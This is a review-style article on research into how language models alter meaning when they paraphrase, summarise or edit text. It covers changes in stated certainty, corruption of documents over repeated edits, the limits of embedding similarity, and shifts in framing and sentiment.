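### Measuring changes in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied certainty with newer models. Let c(x) be how certain a text x sounds, from 0 to 1. For a source and a rewrite of it, the change is

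δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

Certainty distortion is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero, meaning the rewrite sounds either more certain than the source (δ > 0) or less certain (δ < 0).

Nobody can measure c directly, so a model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compared the two texts without being told which was the original. It chose from five options ranging from "clearly A" to "clearly B". It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed, and a pair counted as a tie if the two answers favored different texts. Asking specifically about certainty matters because judges asked only whether the meaning is preserved often accept changed qualifiers.

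To check the judge, Belem and colleagues had 129 people compare 240 pairs. The judge's answers correlated better with the average human answer (0.47) than a typical person's did (0.34). But the people agreed with each other only slightly (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25), so many of the changes the judge counted are probably ones some readers would miss. Comparisons between models, or between increases and decreases, are more informative than the rates themselves.

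Five models, most of them small, rewrote 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The table gives the range of certainty distortion across the models.

| Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5% (GPT-5.4 nano) | 64.0% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Rewrite it in the style of *The New York Times* | 44.3% (GPT-5.4 nano) | 75.3% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) |
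| Paraphrase an X-ray finding | 24.3% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) | 38.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Simplify it for a patient | 12.5% (GPT-5.4 nano) | 26.8% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) |

In one example, a radiologist's report listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as a possible explanation for extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone. Qwen3 8B's paraphrase attributed the space to COPD. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might start treating a disease that the radiologist had only suggested.

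On the scientific sentences, three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, and the other two did each about equally often. On the X-ray sentences, four models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often. Most models also strengthened the least certain scientific sentences (50% to 75% of the time) more often than they weakened the most certain ones (20% to 50%). So even if most of the sources were tentative, and therefore had more room to become confident, that probably wouldn't fully explain the upward skew.

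Larger models still often changed the certainty of claims. In news rewriting, the distortion rate fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, but it was about the same for GPT-5.4 (46.1%) as for the nano version. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty in 31.0% of the news rewrites and raised it in 15.1%. When it paraphrased X-ray findings, however, it raised certainty in 16.2% of cases and lowered it in only 2.8%. The tendency to raise certainty more often than lower it is common, but it depends on the task even within one model.

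Belem and colleagues also tested whole documents, using 500 academic abstracts and 800 X-ray reports. In the abstracts, the five original models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In the X-ray reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5%. These figures are less reliable because the judge first had to match each claim to its counterpart in the rewrite, and the researchers did not check this method against human readers to the same standard.

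### Why do models sound more certain?

Belem and colleagues asked models whether they supported each scientific claim, and found no meaningful correlation (about −0.1) between the answers and how the models changed the claim's certainty. This counts against a simple version of the idea that models turn "may reduce" into "reduces" because their training has led them to "believe" the claim.

Genre partly explains the changes in certainty. In the news rewrites, Claude and Gemini adopted phrases such as "Scientists have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the source's "We find". But plain paraphrases, which keep the source's genre, also changed the certainty of a third or more of the scientific sentences. Compression may contribute too, since dropping hedges shortens a text, but the effect remained when the researchers compared rewrites of similar length.

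Both research teams suspect that preference training is a cause. Belem and colleagues cite work by Kaitlyn Zhou and others (2024), who found that models came to favour confident phrases after this training and that the human raters behind the preference data penalised expressions of uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues studied question answering, so their work does not show that the same thing happens in rewriting.

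### Repeated paraphrasing

When a model repeatedly paraphrased its own output, most changes to the scientific sentences happened in the first round, but certainty kept rising in the X-ray sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share it had made less certain barely changed. X-ray reports contain about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per 100 words as the scientific findings, so later rounds have more to remove.

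Certainty may not keep rising each time a model retells a text. In *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash passed on the important parts of a text 100 times in a row. Hedges tended to disappear, but texts that started with different levels of certainty converged on moderate confidence, so a tentative report would become more confident and a very confident one less so. This does not directly conflict with the X-ray result, because the instruction asked for the important parts rather than a full paraphrase.

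### Evidence from documents in use

Outside experiments, the evidence is only suggestive. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, falling from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Assertive words such as "prove" and "demonstrate" remained as common as before. This pattern could come from models removing hedges or from a change in how researchers write.

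Clinicians' edits also suggest that AI drafts can be too confident. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI-drafted clinical notes with the final versions clinicians approved. Where clinicians replaced text, they added hedging to 4,803 passages that had none and removed all hedging from 3,135. In 84% of the replaced passages, neither version contained hedging. Some of the added caution may reflect the clinician's later judgement rather than a correction of the draft.

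### Do less randomness and better prompts help?

The results of the two main studies seem to conflict on whether it helps to lower a model's temperature, which makes its output less random. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised summary were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend the lower setting. Belem and colleagues found that temperature 0 increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, and that most of the extra changes made the text more certain.

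Both results could be right, because lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most likely wording more often, which helps only if that wording is faithful. If a model paraphrasing the falls report gives "reduces" a 60% chance and "may reduce" a 40% chance at temperature 1, it inflates the claim in 60% of runs at that temperature and in every run at temperature 0. If the probabilities were reversed, temperature 0 would remove the error.

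The studies also used different models and tasks and measured different errors. The temperature result on overgeneralisation is based on just 400 summaries. Neither study supports temperature 0 as a general remedy, and anyone who wants to use it would need to test it on their own model and documents.

Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their prompts one after another: to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the certainty of the original. With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases of scientific findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites. The first two instructions reduced increases and decreases in certainty by similar proportions. Only the third removed most of the skew toward greater certainty.

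A general request for accuracy leaves the model to decide what counts as inaccurate, and it may not treat dropping a "may" as a mistake. Naming the error seems to work better, but about 40% of the rewrites still changed the source's certainty. Increases and decreases were now roughly equal, so the average certainty would show almost no problem even though individual sentences were still unreliable.

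### When models weaken a claim

Some recent models make the opposite error, understating claims, when asked to prepare text for criticism. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from pre-ChatGPT computer science papers to hold up under peer review. A model judge then classified what happened to each original claim. A claim was "softened" if the revision weakened it or limited it to the settings tested, and "retracted" if the revision denied it as originally made.

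| Model | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | 0.4% |

A retraction about the falls trial might read, "These results do not establish that the drug reduces falls." That is correct given how small the groups were, but the report claimed only that the drug *may* reduce falls. A reader of the revision would not know that.

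The wording of the request made a large difference. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, even GPT-6 Astra added no more unsupported qualifications than the authors had used. When they asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph without mentioning review, it added about 80% as many unsupported qualifications as when they asked it to prepare the paragraph for review. The accuracy prompt in 2025 had the opposite effect, although revising a paragraph is a different task from summarising an abstract.

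Two doctoral students compared some of GPT-6 Astra's revisions with the full papers. They found that most of the retractions corrected overstated claims, but most of the added qualifications were redundant. The model was given only the paragraph it revised, so it could not have checked whether the rest of the paper supported the claims it retracted. An author may welcome such a correction as a suggestion, but if it appears unmarked in the revised text, the author has to notice that a conclusion has changed.

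### Is a broader claim always an error?

Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. Peters and Chin-Yee partly agree, since science depends on generalising from samples, the public wants to know what a result means for them now, and generics can make complex findings easier to understand. A model that turns "the drug lowered blood pressure" into "the drug lowers blood pressure" may be right if many earlier trials found the same thing.

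They reply that they did not judge whether any broader claim was true. They used the source as the standard because a user who asks only for a summary has not asked the model to assess how far the results extend. Peters told Live Science, in *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, that a generalisation can seem harmless or even helpful until the reader realises it has changed the original meaning.

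The reply is correct about faithfulness, because a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell which broad claims the researchers made and which the model added. The *Journal Watch* summaries also show that experts can write usefully for doctors without broadening the findings much.

The objection is stronger on severity. The study counts a change of tense and a new treatment recommendation equally, but the recommendation could do far more harm. The paper breaks down the results by type for the four older models. With the plain prompt, each introduced recommendations in only 3 to 6 of its 200 abstract summaries, while generics were much more common. A high rate of overgeneralisation therefore does not mean that a model often gives unsupported medical advice.

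### Exaggeration by press officers and journalists

Human-written media coverage also inflates around 30% of scientific findings, according to Belem and colleagues, who cite Sumner and others (2016) on press releases and health news, along with two other studies. The *Journal Watch* experts are therefore a demanding comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee note that press officers and marketing departments have more reason to exaggerate results, but they did not compare models with those groups.

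Belem and colleagues came closest to such a comparison by checking real news sentences about the same scientific findings. Their judge found changed certainty in 23.9% of the human-written sentences and in 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news rewrites. That suggests the models do more than reproduce journalists' habits. But the researchers used only news sentences that closely matched the original finding, which probably excluded some of the worst human exaggeration. They also caution that the journalists had other information and aims.

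Live Science reported a finding of the overgeneralisation study too broadly. It said that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. The comparison with experts used only 600 of those summaries, and none came from Llama.

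## What happens to meaning when a model edits or rewrites a document?

When a model edits a draft, the draft is the source, and the person who asked for the edit usually expects its meaning to stay the same. In tests, models often change more than they need to in a single edit. Over a long series of edits, the damage adds up, and most of it comes from a few large errors.

### Writing with a model

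Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 people to a group that could use GPT-4o mini however they liked, and the other 45 wrote alone. Of the 55, 28 generated little or none of their text with the model, and 27 relied on it heavily.

A model judge then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among the people who wrote alone. That is a relative increase, so if 30% of the essays written alone were neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would be.

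The paper concludes that the heavy users' essays fail to convey their actual opinions. The experiment can't show this, because the questionnaire before the task covered writing habits and attitudes to AI but not money or happiness. Participants also chose how heavily to use the model. Those with no firm view may have been more willing to let it write, and they might have written neutral essays without it. Comparing all 55 people who had access to the model with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem, because people were assigned to those two groups at random.

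Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone. An author's satisfaction is therefore a poor sign that a text still says what the author meant.

### Editing a finished draft

The second part of the study avoids self-selection. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students each wrote an opinion piece on self-driving cars, received an expert's comments and revised the piece. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared each model's revision with the student's.

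The researchers measured the changes with text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. The students' revisions moved their essays a short distance in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained no human-written essays. The students and the models worked from the same comments, so the comments alone do not explain the difference.

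Abdulhai and colleagues found shifts in meaning even when they asked only for grammar edits, but the shifts were much larger when the model also received the expert's comments. On one embedding model, the average shift with the comments was 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.012 and 0.013 without them. Many of the comments were about claims, evidence and reasoning, so a model that received them along with a request to fix the grammar had conflicting instructions. Some of the changes in content may be ones the expert recommended.

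The paper's "minimal" edits are also less minimal than the name implies. According to the appendix, the prompt for them was to rewrite the essay at a similar length.

Individual revisions are better evidence that meaning changed. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude, asked for a grammar edit, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, so the reason given now supports the opposite conclusion. It also dropped "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently.

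In another case, a student listed four objections to self-driving cars before supporting them. GPT-5 mini's general revision kept the student's conclusion but dropped most of the objections, replacing the list with a clause about the technology being imperfect and needing regulation.

The paper does not report how many of the revisions changed a claim or a conclusion, so these cases show that such changes happen but not how often. The three models are also small, and newer models may be better at leaving claims unchanged when the request is narrow. Liao and colleagues' polishing test with GPT-6 Astra suggests this, though it covered only added qualifications.

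### What can embedding distance prove?

Researchers usually compare two embeddings, a and b, by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and it falls as their directions diverge. It is not a reliable measure of shared meaning, because it can increase when the texts share less meaning or decrease when they share more.

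*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence about research grants. In one, more funding "may be available", and in the other, it "may very well be available". Their similarity is 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98, although the two sentences now disagree. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) offers a reason: the usual definition of semantic similarity is based mainly on topic, which a sentence and its negation share, and leaves out negation.

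Wording matters too. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) points out that people normally reverse a statement by adding or swapping a word and keeping the rest, while a faithful restatement may share hardly any words with the original. The study measures this with Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both together. Here is how it works for a sentence from the falls trial, "The drug may reduce falls in this age group":

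| New sentence | Same meaning? | Words shared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug may increase falls in this age group | No | 8 of 10 | 0.80 |
| People over 65 might fall less often on this treatment | Yes | 1 of 18 | 0.06 |

In the study's own texts, average word overlap was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for faithful restatements. On one small test set, with eight cases of each kind, cosine similarity scored the reversal higher than the faithful restatement in every comparison. According to the study, comparing lightly edited reversals with full restatements makes embeddings look worse than they are, because word overlap favours the reversals. The study does not conclude that embeddings contain no information about negation.

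*Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) found that style also affects embeddings. In general revisions of the student essays, the models cut pronoun use by 40% to 60% and increased adjective use by 57% to 90%. Some of the distance the essays moved in embedding space must therefore come from turning personal prose into formal prose.

The embedding results therefore show that the models changed the essays more than their authors did, and more uniformly, but not how much of that change was in meaning. A small distance wouldn't show that the meaning was preserved either, because swapping "perks" and "cons" in the student's sentence would reverse its reasoning and might barely move its embedding. To find out whether a claim survived, someone has to compare the original claim with the rewritten one.

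### Twenty edits in a row

In long projects, a model may edit the same file many times, and the user may not reread all of it after each edit. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested repeated editing in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, using a benchmark called DELEGATE-52. It has 310 sets of real documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and music notation. The main document in each set is 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. The model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that isn't needed for the task.

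Having experts write a correct answer for every edit would be very expensive, so Laban and colleagues used edits that can be undone. For example, one instruction is to split a charity's ledger into a separate file for each expense category, and the reverse instruction is to merge the files into one ledger in date order. The model carries out each instruction in a new session, without access to the earlier version. If it makes no mistakes, the result is the original ledger.

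One such pair is a round trip, and the test chains ten of them with different tasks, for 20 interactions in all. The score after k interactions is

RS@k(s) = sim(s, ŝ)

where s is the original document, ŝ is the version after k/2 round trips, and sim is a similarity between 0 and 1, which the paper reports as a percentage.

Each domain has its own similarity function, which compares content rather than wording. For a recipe, a program called a parser extracts the ingredients (40% of the score), the steps (40%) and the tips (20%). Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply, even though only one character is different.

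The test included 19 models. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The best three models lost an average of 25 points by the end, and all 19 lost about half on average. Each parser gives some parts of a document more weight than others, so a 25-point loss does not mean that a quarter of the words were wrong.

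A short test can poorly predict how models will perform on a longer one. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had the same score after two interactions, but Kimi was almost 16 points ahead by the end.

Models edited Python code more reliably than most other kinds of document. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. For Python, 17 of the 19 models met that standard, but Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured files than on ordinary prose. Laban and colleagues link this to training, since developers can automatically check whether code works and reward the model when it does. Developers have no such check for most prose.

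Document length also made a large difference. In a separate test with five domains, GPT-5.4 finished with a score of 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000.

### Does the loss slow down?

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8% after its first round trip and 80.9% after its tenth. If it had kept losing 3.2% of its remaining score on each trip, it would have ended at about 72% (0.968¹⁰), so the loss slowed. Over the last five trips, it lost only about 1.4% of the remaining score each time.

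Laban and colleagues expect that the test would have shown greater losses if it had not repeated any tasks. Most of the document sets had fewer than ten editing tasks, so some had to be reused, and repeating a task does much less damage than introducing a new one. When GPT-5.4 carried out one task and its reverse ten times, its average score fell from 94.0 to 87.1. With a mixture of tasks on the same documents, it fell from 94.7 to 66.9.

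Averaging across documents can also make the loss appear to slow down. Suppose that half the documents lose nothing and the other half lose 6.4% on every round trip. The average after one round trip is again 96.8%, but after ten it is about 76% instead of 72%, although no document's rate of loss has changed. The average falls more slowly over time because the fragile documents lose more in the early round trips than in the later ones.

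Gemini's results were very uneven. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a drop of at least ten points in one round trip. Only 38.1% of Gemini's runs had one within 20 interactions, but these failures caused 86.3% of its total loss. They lowered scores by an average of 19.2 points across all runs, or about 50 points across the runs that had at least one. The remaining runs lost only a few points. Gemini's score of 80.9 therefore averages many documents in good condition with some that it badly damaged.

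Nor does the loss stop at 20 interactions. GPT-5.4's score was still falling after 100, when it was below 60.

### Would better tools prevent it?

In the main test, the models had to write out the whole document after every edit, so they could alter parts unrelated to the edit. Laban and colleagues also tested four models with tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools, by about six points on average.

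The programmer Simon Willison disputed this result in a May 2026 Hacker News thread, *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*. He argued that writing a file with a basic tool still means reproducing the whole document, whereas modern coding agents have commands that replace or insert a particular piece of text and leave the rest unchanged. He noted that the models could have made such changes by running code, but the prompt left the choice to them.

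The study's own figures give this objection some support:

| Model | Share of edits made only by running code | Final score without tools | Final score with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39% | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 60.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 49.5 | 40.4 |

All four models did worse with tools. The two that used code the most lost about three points, and the two that mostly wrote files out lost eight or nine, but four models are too few to establish the cause.

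Targeted commands would probably help most with small edits, such as correcting one date in a long report. But many of the benchmark's tasks reorganise the whole document, and the benchmark excludes tasks that a short program could do alone. Sorting expenses into categories, for example, requires a judgement about each entry, and a replace command does not make that judgement more reliable.

In Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published the same month, Laban and colleagues responded to the wider discussion. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and their set of tools as simplified. They add that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checking steps and specialised software, but they give no scores for such systems to show by how much.

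### What the round trips leave out

The round-trip method also can't show whether an error occurred in the edit or in its reversal, and it reveals little about the quality of the edit itself. A partly completed edit would be easier to undo, which would raise the model's score. A model judge found such partial attempts in 16.7% of the steps it examined, so the scores may be slightly too high. But the test may overstate the errors in ordinary use, because few users would put a document through ten transformations and reverse each one without looking at the results.

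Every task in DELEGATE-52 also needs an exact reverse, which rules out requests such as "improve the style", so the benchmark does not measure the kind of editing that Abdulhai and colleagues studied. In their study, models changed essays when they were free to choose the wording, whereas DELEGATE-52 tests models under precise instructions and finds that they lose content.

The newest models in the test date from early 2026, and there seem to be no public scores for models released after April of that year. Later models would probably do better, since GPT-5.4 scored 71.5 and the tested version of GPT-4o, released 16 months earlier, scored 14.7.

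### Repeated translation and paraphrase

Earlier studies used a simpler kind of chain, modelled on the children's game in which players whisper a message from one to the next. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item began with a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell from the lorry and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. With Thai as the other language, Llama 3.1 8B produced these versions:

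| Round trip | What happened, according to the text |
|---|---|
| 2 | A stone slab fell from the lorry and damaged a car worth up to £50,000 |
| 10 | A bus received a $50,000 fine after a large rock fell from it |
| 50 | A bus received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion |
| 100 | A small car received the compensation |

By the tenth version, the lorry had become a bus and the car's value was given as the amount of the fine. By the fiftieth, the fine had become compensation.

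Mohamed and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the claims in each version against the original text. They call the resulting score factuality, but it measures faithfulness. Llama's score on news articles fell more than four times as fast when the text was translated through Thai as when it was translated through French. They suggest this is because the models had seen less Thai in training. Chains through four languages scored lowest. By the tenth round, the original supported only about 5% of their claims.

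The models also lost content without translation, when they repeatedly rephrased 30 news articles in English under an instruction to preserve the full meaning. The loss had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds.

Lowering the temperature reduced the loss. With almost no randomness, Llama's translations through French lost a little in the first two rounds and then stayed stable, while at a temperature of 1 they kept getting worse. A likely reason is that a model without randomness soon reaches a wording that comes back unchanged when it is translated into French and back. Any errors from the first rounds then stay in the text. More restrictive prompts, which told the model not to add, omit or modify any details, also helped.

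Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked at where such chains end up. They ran chains of 50 steps from 20 starting texts, with instructions to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They then fitted a line to the results:

final value = I + s × initial value

Here the value is a property of the text, such as its length or how positive it sounds, and I and s are constants estimated from the data. If s is close to 0, every chain ends at about the same value, whatever value it started with. A chain would leave the value I / (1 − s) unchanged, and Perez and colleagues call this value an attractor.

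Suppose positivity runs from −1 to 1, and the line that predicts a text's final score from its starting score has intercept I = 0.6 and slope s = 0.25. A rather negative text that starts at −0.4 would end at 0.5 after repeated rewrites. The attractor, the score at which a text would end where it started, is 0.8. A bias too small to notice in one rewrite could produce this shift if every rewrite pushed the text the same way. The pull was stronger for open-ended instructions than for rephrasing.

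These four properties (the others were toxicity and reading difficulty) do not measure meaning, and a text can become shorter or easier without becoming false. But the result may explain why the essay revisions moved in a common direction, and why certainty can keep rising when a model repeatedly paraphrases medical reports.

The models in both studies were much weaker than current ones, and most had between seven and nine billion parameters. A strong model would be unlikely to turn a lorry into a bus within ten translations. In both studies, narrower instructions reduced the changes but did not prevent them. Models also lost content in DELEGATE-52, where all the instructions were precise, though it did not compare them with open ones.

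### Why the damage is hard to see

Every version of the lorry story is in fluent English. Models write fluently whether or not the text matches the source, so readers see few signs that an edit has introduced errors. If an edit changed "adults over 65" to "adults over 55" in the falls report, the report would read just as well as before.

Stronger models' errors may be harder to notice. In DELEGATE-52, missing content accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss with the weakest models, but only 22% to 27% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the Claude models' loss came from content that was still there but wrong. A user may notice that a ledger has shrunk from 100 entries to 60, but miss wrong amounts in a ledger that still has all 100 because it looks complete.

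Spot checks don't work well when errors are sparse. If three of the 100 entries are wrong, a reviewer who checks ten at random has a 73% chance of missing all three. Testing the model beforehand has the same weakness. Only 6.5% of Gemini's runs had a critical failure in the first round trip, so someone who tried it once and checked the result carefully would probably find nothing seriously wrong.

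Automatic checks can miss the damage too. Laban and colleagues compared their parsers with general-purpose measures, including embeddings and GPT-5.4 used as a judge. Embeddings and GPT-5.4 both tended to give damaged documents high scores because they still looked much like the originals. GPT-5.4 did best, but when the two documents were of similar length, its ratings correlated at only 0.47 with the parsers' scores.

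In a chain of edits, each damaged version becomes the source for the next edit. If a ledger already contains a wrong amount, a model that copies the amount exactly is faithful to its source. A reviewer who compares the new version with the previous one will see no change in that amount. Only a comparison with the original, or with another version from before the error, would reveal it.

Marking the changes helps a reviewer find an isolated error, but it helps less when the model has reworded most of the text. In the student essays, the models replaced far more words than the students did in their own revisions. A marked-up copy of a model's revision would highlight most of the page, and a reversal like the one from "perks" to "drawbacks" would be one highlighted phrase among hundreds that don't change the meaning.

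## Do models slant the wording of what they summarise?

Two summaries can agree on every fact and still lead readers to different conclusions. Both of these are accurate accounts of the falls trial:

> Summary A: More than a third fewer people fell while taking a drug that may reduce falls in adults over 65 (14 of 100, compared with 22 of 100 on placebo). Two people taking the drug developed kidney problems.

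> Summary B: Two of 100 adults over 65 developed kidney problems on a drug that may reduce falls. Most people did not fall even without the drug (78 of 100 on placebo, compared with 86 of 100 on the drug).

Both keep the "may", and a reader could work out the figures in one from the figures in the other. But A starts with the benefit, while B starts with the harm. A gives the relative drop in falls, which sounds large, while B counts the people who did not fall, which makes the drug seem less useful. The words "even without it" add to that impression. A hospital committee that read only A would probably be keener to stock the drug than one that read only B. Checking each claim against the report would not reveal the slant, because the report supports every claim in both.

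Models change the tone of what they summarise. In the largest recent test, they toned down slanted articles much more often than they slanted neutral ones, but not evenly across political parties.

### Changes of sentiment

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured framing through sentiment. GPT-4o mini labelled each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The framing-change rate is the share of source-summary pairs whose labels differ.

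They also measured whether summaries favoured the opening of the source. They split each source into thirds and compared each third's embedding with the summary's. A summary counted as favouring the opening if its cosine similarity to the first third was more than 0.05 higher than its similarity to the middle third.

The sources were 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the broadcasters NPR and CNN. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, an earlier version of the paper, covers four models. Alessa and colleagues added Gemma and Qwen after a peer reviewer asked why they were missing.

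| Model | Framing changed, reviews | Framing changed, interviews | Favoured opening, reviews | Favoured opening, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |

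Among the original four models, the most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral. Phi-3 made this change in 21.2% of its summaries, which accounts for most of its high rate. The other three made it in 6.2% to 7.4%. Reversals between positive and negative were rare, at 1.6% to 4.0% of reviews and under 1% of interviews. In the interviews, models turned negative sources neutral (8.9% to 13.1%) somewhat more often than they turned neutral ones negative (7.3% to 8.6%).

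Some of these changes are probably mistakes by the judge, GPT-4o mini, which agreed with the customer's star rating on 92% of 500 reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of reviews and, independently, 8% of summaries, about 15% of pairs would have different labels even if no summary had changed anything, which is about the rate measured for Llama and GPT-3.5 on reviews. The real share of false alarms should be lower, because the judge often makes the same mistake on a text and its summary, and because star ratings do not perfectly match what customers write. Still, the measured rate is not a reliable count of slanted summaries.

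A single label also describes mixed opinions poorly. One customer praised a tablet as fun and light, complained about its storage and battery, and finally returned it. The judge labelled the review neutral and GPT-3.5's summary negative. The summary left out that the customer still enjoyed the tablet most of the time, but it mentioned the return and some of the praise, so a shopper might consider it fair.

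The measure of whether summaries favour the opening of a source has a similar weakness, because people often put their main point first. Alessa and colleagues argued that every part of an interview is equally valid. The academic overseeing the peer review disagreed, saying that if this were so, there would be no reason to summarise an interview.

### The buying experiment

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether a change of framing affects decisions. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or model-written summaries of those reviews. Summary readers said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the original reviews. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

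This is a difference of 32 percentage points. In relative terms, people were 62% more likely to say they would buy, but the university and the published paper both describe them as "32% more likely" to buy.

A more important limitation is that the researchers chose only summaries in which a model had turned a neutral or negative review positive. In the main test, this happened in about 4% of review summaries for each of the original four models, and the most common change was from positive to neutral. The experiment therefore shows that a badly distorted summary can have a large effect on what people say they would buy, but not that AI summaries make people buy more in general. A shop whose summaries mostly toned down praise might sell less.

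The summaries were also much shorter than the reviews. No group read short, faithful summaries of the same reviews, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from framing and how much from length.

### Is any summary free of framing?

One peer reviewer of the study objected that a shift in emphasis or tone may be reasonable editorial judgement. The reviewer added that, without human summaries for comparison, nobody can tell whether the models do worse than people.

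Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) made that comparison in *Frame In, Frame Out*, using 15,499 summaries of BBC articles from 27 systems, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Claude. They counted a summary as framed if it presented the article through a recognisable interpretation, for example by using evaluative words or assigning blame. In one case, the human-written summary reported a study's finding that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. One system wrote that the country had been hit by "a growing scandal" over meat.

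Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. An expert labelled 320 of the summaries and settled doubtful cases with a second expert. The vote agreed with the expert labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.616, about 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The expert disagreed with 22.2% of the models' "framed" labels and 16.3% of their "not framed" labels. Overall, the models and the expert therefore disagreed on between 16% and 22% of summaries, depending on how many received each label.

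That is too many errors to trust the verdict on any one summary, but averages over many summaries can be corrected. If the models labelled a share p of a system's summaries as framed, Pastorino and Moosavi estimate the true rate as

0.778p + 0.163(1 − p)

For example, if the models labelled 24% as framed, the corrected estimate is 31%. The correction assumes that the models make the same kinds of error on every writer's text. All 320 expert-labelled summaries came from systems, so the comparison with human writers would be inaccurate if the models judge human writing differently.

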